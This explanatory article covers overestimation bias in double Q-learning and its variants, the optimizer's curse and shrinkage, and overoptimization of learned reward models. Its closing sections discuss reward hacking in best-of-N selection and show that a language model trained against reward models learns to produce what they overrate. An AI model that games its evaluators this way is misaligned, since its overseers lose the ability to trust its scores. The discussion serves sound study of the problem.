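Using two separate networks lowered the bias the most, often making it negative. This version is the closest to the original double Q-learning, and it beat Double DQN, but by only 23%. Its final score was higher in 35 games and lower in 21. The table gives final scores for some of the games where the versions differ most. From left to right, the versions' estimates generally go from too high towards too low.

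| Game | Double DQN | Two heads | Partly shared | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 3,544 | 5,609 | 9,559 | 7,593 |
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,121 | 5,085 |
| Centipede | 4,942 | 4,993 | 2,623 | 1,875 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |

In Space Invaders, overestimation fell with each reduction in sharing, but the score was highest with partial sharing. The score in Demon Attack rose with each reduction, while the score in H.E.R.O. fell.

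A further experiment on 11 games also gave each value function its own memory, half the usual size, so that no stored step trained both. In the two-headed version, this brought the bias closer to zero but lowered the scores slightly. With two separate networks, it lowered the estimates further, and the agent played much worse.

Less bias often went with better play, but the version with the least overestimation did not play best. Nagarajan and his co-authors could not change the bias without also changing how the networks learn. Two separate networks don't benefit from each other's training, and if each has its own memory, it learns from only half the data. Either change can hurt an agent even if its values become more accurate. The new versions also train half as often as Double DQN, but this does not explain their gains, because Double DQN did no better when the researchers halved its training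 rate.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

In robotics and other tasks with continuous actions, a different correction became standard. An agent that can turn a joint by any angle can't compare every action, so it trains one network to choose actions and others to value them. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed valuing the chosen action with two networks and using the lower value:

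target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

This method, clipped double Q-learning, has less in common with double Q-learning than its name suggests, because both networks value the same action a′, learn from the same data and move towards the same target. It corrects overestimation by using the lower of the two networks' estimates. If each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the lower one is on average 0.5 too low, just as the higher one is on average 0.5 too high. This downward bias offsets the maximization bias that arises because the agent seeks out actions with high estimates. But the size of the offset depends on how much the two estimates differ, which need not match the maximization bias. If both networks overvalue an action by the same amount, using the lower estimate does not reduce the error.

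Lan and colleagues' Maxmin Q-learning makes the pessimism adjustable. For each action, it takes the minimum over a chosen number of value functions, and then it takes the maximum over actions. Using more value functions lowers the estimate.

### Settling on a value that is too low

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, found that estimates that are a little too low can hinder learning, even though they may seem safer than estimates that are too high. They modelled a network's imperfect fit by adding fresh random error, which never averages out, to every value after each round of updates.

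The example has two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. In the second, it receives 1 per step forever, which is worth 100. Staying forever is worth 110, so leaving is a mistake. The errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and +1.

Ren and colleagues looked for values of the first state that a round of updates leaves unchanged on average. They found three: the true value, 110, and two others at about 100.16 and 101.16. At 100.16, the target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, and the target for leaving is 100. This gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, which can be as large as 1, so the estimates that choose the action favour staying only 62% of the time. The average value is then 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, which is 100.16 again. The low value leads the agent to choose the wrong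 action often, which keeps the value low.

Values below the middle one, 101.16, drift down towards 100.16 on average, and values above it climb to 110. Because the errors are about as large as the distance between the two lower values, a chance upward error can push a low estimate past 101.16. The low value therefore delays learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. Ren and colleagues compared it to a saddle point, a flat region where an optimization process can get stuck for a while.

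They also proved that double Q-learning's resting values in this model are always the true values of some policy, so these values can be below the optimum but never above it. Clipped double Q-learning also has several resting values in a slightly altered example. Their remedy calculates a lower bound from a simplified version of the task and raises any target that falls below it. They reported clear gains on Atari games.

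This is not a reason to go back to ordinary Q-learning, because double Q-learning can at least settle on the right answer. Under the same model, ordinary Q-learning's values for both states would settle at about 133, and staying would have the higher estimated value only about 60% of the time.

### Adjusting the correction

Underestimation can also become severe when there are many actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, from August 2026, tests this on a single state with 80 actions. Each action leads back to the same state and gives a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the correct value is 0. With γ = 0.95, the final estimate averaged over 1,000 runs was +39.6 for Q-learning and −53.5 for double Q-learning.

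The second figure is surprising, because the double estimator has no bias when all options are equally good and its two sets of estimates are independent. The way the agent collects data probably breaks the independence. It mostly tries actions with high combined values in the two tables, so an action whose value is too high in one table and too low in the other can go untried for a long time. During that time, the action keeps the highest value in the first table, so updates to that table keep using the low value from the second. This could not happen in van Hasselt's roulette experiment, where every trial updated all the actions.

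The paper's remedy uses one table to shortlist K actions, then takes the highest value that the other table gives any of them. The choice of K matters, since the estimate was −8.0 with K = 5, −0.6 with K = 6 and +4.1 with K = 7. For 20 actions, the best K was 3 and hardly changed with the amount of reward noise, but finding it was easy only because the true value was known. The deep-network version beat the best competing method by 53% in a small version of Asterix. That game has only a handful of actions, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform in recommender systems and language models, which the paper gives as uses for large action sets.

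A fixed K also applies the same correction in every state, although maximization bias varies from state to state. Zu and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting TD Target Aggregation under Uncertainty in Q-Learning*, object that the maximum always takes the largest estimate, however unreliable it is, and change how DQN combines the next state's values. *ADDQ* adapts the correction locally, building on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the distribution of possible returns, not just their average. Its developers tested it on small tabular problems, Atari games and simulated robots, but their convergence proof, like van Hasselt's, covers only the tabular case.

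## How is this related to the optimizer's curse and to optimization pressure on errors?

Q-learning's maximization bias is one case of a general problem with choosing by estimates. A company that funds the project with the highest estimated profit should expect to earn less than the estimate, even if its analysts' estimates for each project are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and analysed it for decision analysis, the field that advises organisations on choices under uncertainty.

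### Why the chosen option disappoints

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate, which is right on average. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the truly best option. Then:

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than m, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than Vₖ. The last expression is zero on average because the estimate of m is right on average. The disappointment, Vₖ − μₖ, therefore cannot be negative on average, and its average is positive if there is any chance of picking a worse option.

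In the optimizer's curse, disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Maximization bias is measured against the highest true value among all the options, so average disappointment exceeds it by the average value lost from choosing an option that isn't the best.

If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, nothing is lost by choosing wrongly, and both quantities are 0.85. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published figures too low. They replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

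| Separation Δ | Disappointment, as printed | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The printed 0.22 is actually the maximization bias at a separation of 1.0, where the highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1. The other 0.32 is the loss from picking a worse option 27% of the time. The uncorrected table still appears in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

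The optimizer's curse was described before it had that name. In 1974 Brown described an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and in 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise". In auctions the effect is known as the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Suppose several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, and each company's estimate is right on average. The company that bids the most has probably overestimated the value, so it tends to pay too much. In an auction each estimate comes from a different bidder, whereas in the optimizer's curse one decision maker has all the estimates.

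The mistake is still common. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published over the past decade in *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler's article appeared. All but two used a fitted model to evaluate a decision policy, which tends to exaggerate the policy's benefit because of the winner's curse.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states a prior, a probability distribution for the true values. The analyst then combines it with each estimate and chooses the option with the highest revised value. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the revised value is a weighted average:

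revised value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Noisier estimates get less weight and end up closer to the prior mean.

Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2, and the highest of the three is 0.85 × √2, or about 1.20, on average. The true value of the option with the highest estimate averages only about 0.60. Here w is one half, so the remedy halves every estimate, which lowers the average highest estimate to about 0.60 and matches the chosen option's average true value.

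The gap disappears because a revised value is the average true value of an option given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information. Being right on average for a given true value is a different property, and it no longer holds for an estimate selected because it was the highest.

If all options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) simulated a charity evaluator that compares 30 programmes by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the 15 well-tested programmes and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. When the evaluator ranked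 programmes by their raw estimates, it picked a speculative one 93% of the time, although these were no better on average. Shrinkage multiplies the well-tested programmes' estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones' by 0.2. With the shrunken estimates, the evaluator picked a well-tested programme 90% of the time and saved more lives.

The simulation works so well because titotal knew the true distributions. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them. In the three-option example, an analyst who assumes a prior variance of 3 instead of 1 multiplies the estimate by three quarters and reports 0.90 for an option worth 0.60. Assuming a variance of one third gives 0.30. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people usually have less information than the true prior contains, so they tend to choose a prior that is too wide, and part of the curse remains.

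Leaving the estimates alone also amounts to choosing a prior, one so wide that every value is about equally plausible. That is rarely a sensible belief about charities or investments. The estimates also provide information about the prior. If their variance is 2 and the error variance is known to be 1, the remaining variance of 1 must come from differences in the true values. Three options are far too few for this calculation, but a company that has run hundreds of similar experiments can do it well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses this kind of model for experiments, with a shared spread of true effects and a separate factor that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

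This does not help much with unusual decisions. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse because the quantities are so hard to estimate. It does discount some uncertain evidence, for example by multiplying the effect found in deworming studies by 0.13.

### Shrinkage compared with double estimation

The double estimator requires no prior and no knowledge of the error variance, but it requires a second, independent set of estimates. In the three-option example, splitting the data in half to get that second set doubles the error variance. The option with the highest estimate in the first half is then worth 0.49 on average, and its estimate from the second half also averages 0.49.

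| Method | Average stated value | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Shrinkage with the correct prior | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Double estimator, data split in half | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both remedies estimate the chosen option's value correctly on average, and both average estimates are below 0.85, the average true value of the best of the three options. With a correct prior, shrinkage works better here because it uses all the data to make the choice. Data scientists apply the double estimator's principle when they choose a model on one part of their data and measure its accuracy on another. If they collect new data for the second part, measuring accuracy separately doesn't make their choice of model worse.

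Double estimation suits Q-learning better than correcting the estimates with a prior. A designer seldom has a good prior for the action values in every state or knows how noisy each estimate is, but the agent keeps collecting experience that it can divide between two tables.

In a one-off decision, the inflated estimate also does no further damage once the company learns that the project earned less than expected. Q-learning uses the inflated value to update its estimates for earlier states, so the error affects later choices as well as forecasts.

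The statistician Andrew Gelman describes an intermediate case in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In a decision tree, chance determines which situation arises, and the decision maker then picks the better of two options. To value the tree, an analyst takes the higher estimate in each situation and averages over the situations. If the two options are always equally good and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, each maximum is about 0.56 too high on average, and so is the value of the tree. With more situations, the error in the tree's value varies less, but its average stays the same. Q-learning's target also takes a maximum in each possible next state and averages over those states, but Q-learning uses its own output as an input and Gelman's tree does not.

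### How the gap grows with optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for options that score highly. The simplest measure is the number of options it compares. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes figures from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence for equally good options with normally distributed errors. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty.

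With normal errors, the gap grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so each further increase takes many more options. With other error distributions, the gap grows differently. In the table below, all options are equally good and the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exponential errors are mostly a little below zero, with occasional large positive values.

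| Number of options | Uniform errors | Normal errors | Exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

The shape of the error distribution hardly matters with three options, but with 1,000 the overestimate depends almost entirely on how often the evaluator makes very large positive errors. A test on a few dozen ordinary cases would reveal little about how often those errors occur.

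Searching through more options can be worthwhile even though it widens the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value. With normal true values and normal errors of equal variance, the winner's true value is on average half its estimate, however many options there are. Going from three options to thirty raises the average gap from 0.60 to 1.44, but it raises the winner's average true value by the same amount.

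David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional variant, which is the same effect as the optimizer's curse, selecting for a high score selects for the error in the score as well as for the goal. They distinguish it from extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between score and goal breaks down at extreme values. Extremal Goodhart can make the chosen option worse as well as disappointing.

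For example, suppose candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an evaluator scores them correctly. The exception is that each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 0 but scoring 10. The best-scoring of 10 candidates is worth 1.52 on average, and the best-scoring of 100 is worth 2.27. With 1,000 candidates the average falls to 1.19, because they usually include an overrated one, which gets the top score. With 10,000 it is practically 0.

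*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents an exact model that shows the same pattern. One evaluator overrates outputs that are rare at first. As optimization against it increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. With a second evaluator, which overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

### Selecting outputs with a learned reward model

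Developers of language models face this problem because they cannot ask a person to judge every response. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and optimize for high scores from it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one that scores highest.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of increasing optimization pressure. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, so that they could compute what they treated as the true score of every response, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As the pressure increased, the smaller model's score for the selected responses kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then levelled off or fell, which they called overoptimization.

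*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Its theoretical model treats responses as options with normally distributed values. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so searching beyond those responses brings no benefit. The possible gain therefore grows at most as the square root of log M, the same slow rate as in the optimizer's curse.

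To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

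The experiment gives stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better than the formula did. The gold model is also only a stand-in, and the researchers left tests with human preferences to future work.

One precaution is to search less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that best-of-N becomes more prone to the winner's curse as N grows, and that hedging improves results. Hedging favours high-scoring responses but does not always return the top one.

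### Errors that evaluators share

Double Q-learning also suggests selecting a response with one reward model and scoring it with a second as a precaution. This works fully only if the two models' errors are independent.

Suppose two evaluators score ten equally good options. Each evaluator's error for an option is the sum of two independent normal parts with variance 1, one shared by both evaluators and one its own. The first evaluator's errors have variance 2, so its top score is too high by 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, on average. Half of that comes from the shared part, so the second evaluator's score for the same option is about 1.09 too high on average. If the two evaluators' errors were independent, the second score would be right on average.

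Averaging the two evaluators' scores before choosing would only lower the excess from 2.18 to 1.88. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of such evaluators would still leave it at 1.54, because averaging removes only errors that differ between evaluators.

Smith and Winkler showed that errors shared between options reduce the disappointment. For example, several plans for the same field may rely on the same wrong estimate of the oil in place. Such errors also reduce maximization bias. Errors shared between evaluators have the opposite effect, because they let an option that the first evaluator overrated pass the second check too.

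*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers were better. Agreement among the evaluators is therefore not evidence that they are right, and finding the error requires an outside measure of quality.

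Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models withstood optimization much better than single reward models, especially if their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training). The ensembles still failed where all members made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four evaluators in their tests were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

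A further test avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five evaluators scored them. Averaging the scores of all five evaluators, instead of using just one, reduced the overstatement of the winning answer's score by 0.107 and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. But selecting by this average still gave a correct answer for only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly selected better answers than the plain average.

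These results concern candidates from a fixed model. When developers train the language model against the evaluators, it learns to produce more of whatever the evaluators overrate, so errors that were rare among the original candidates can become common. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the evaluators' errors still average zero and their spread stays within the same limit after each adaptation. Training the model against the evaluators can break that condition.
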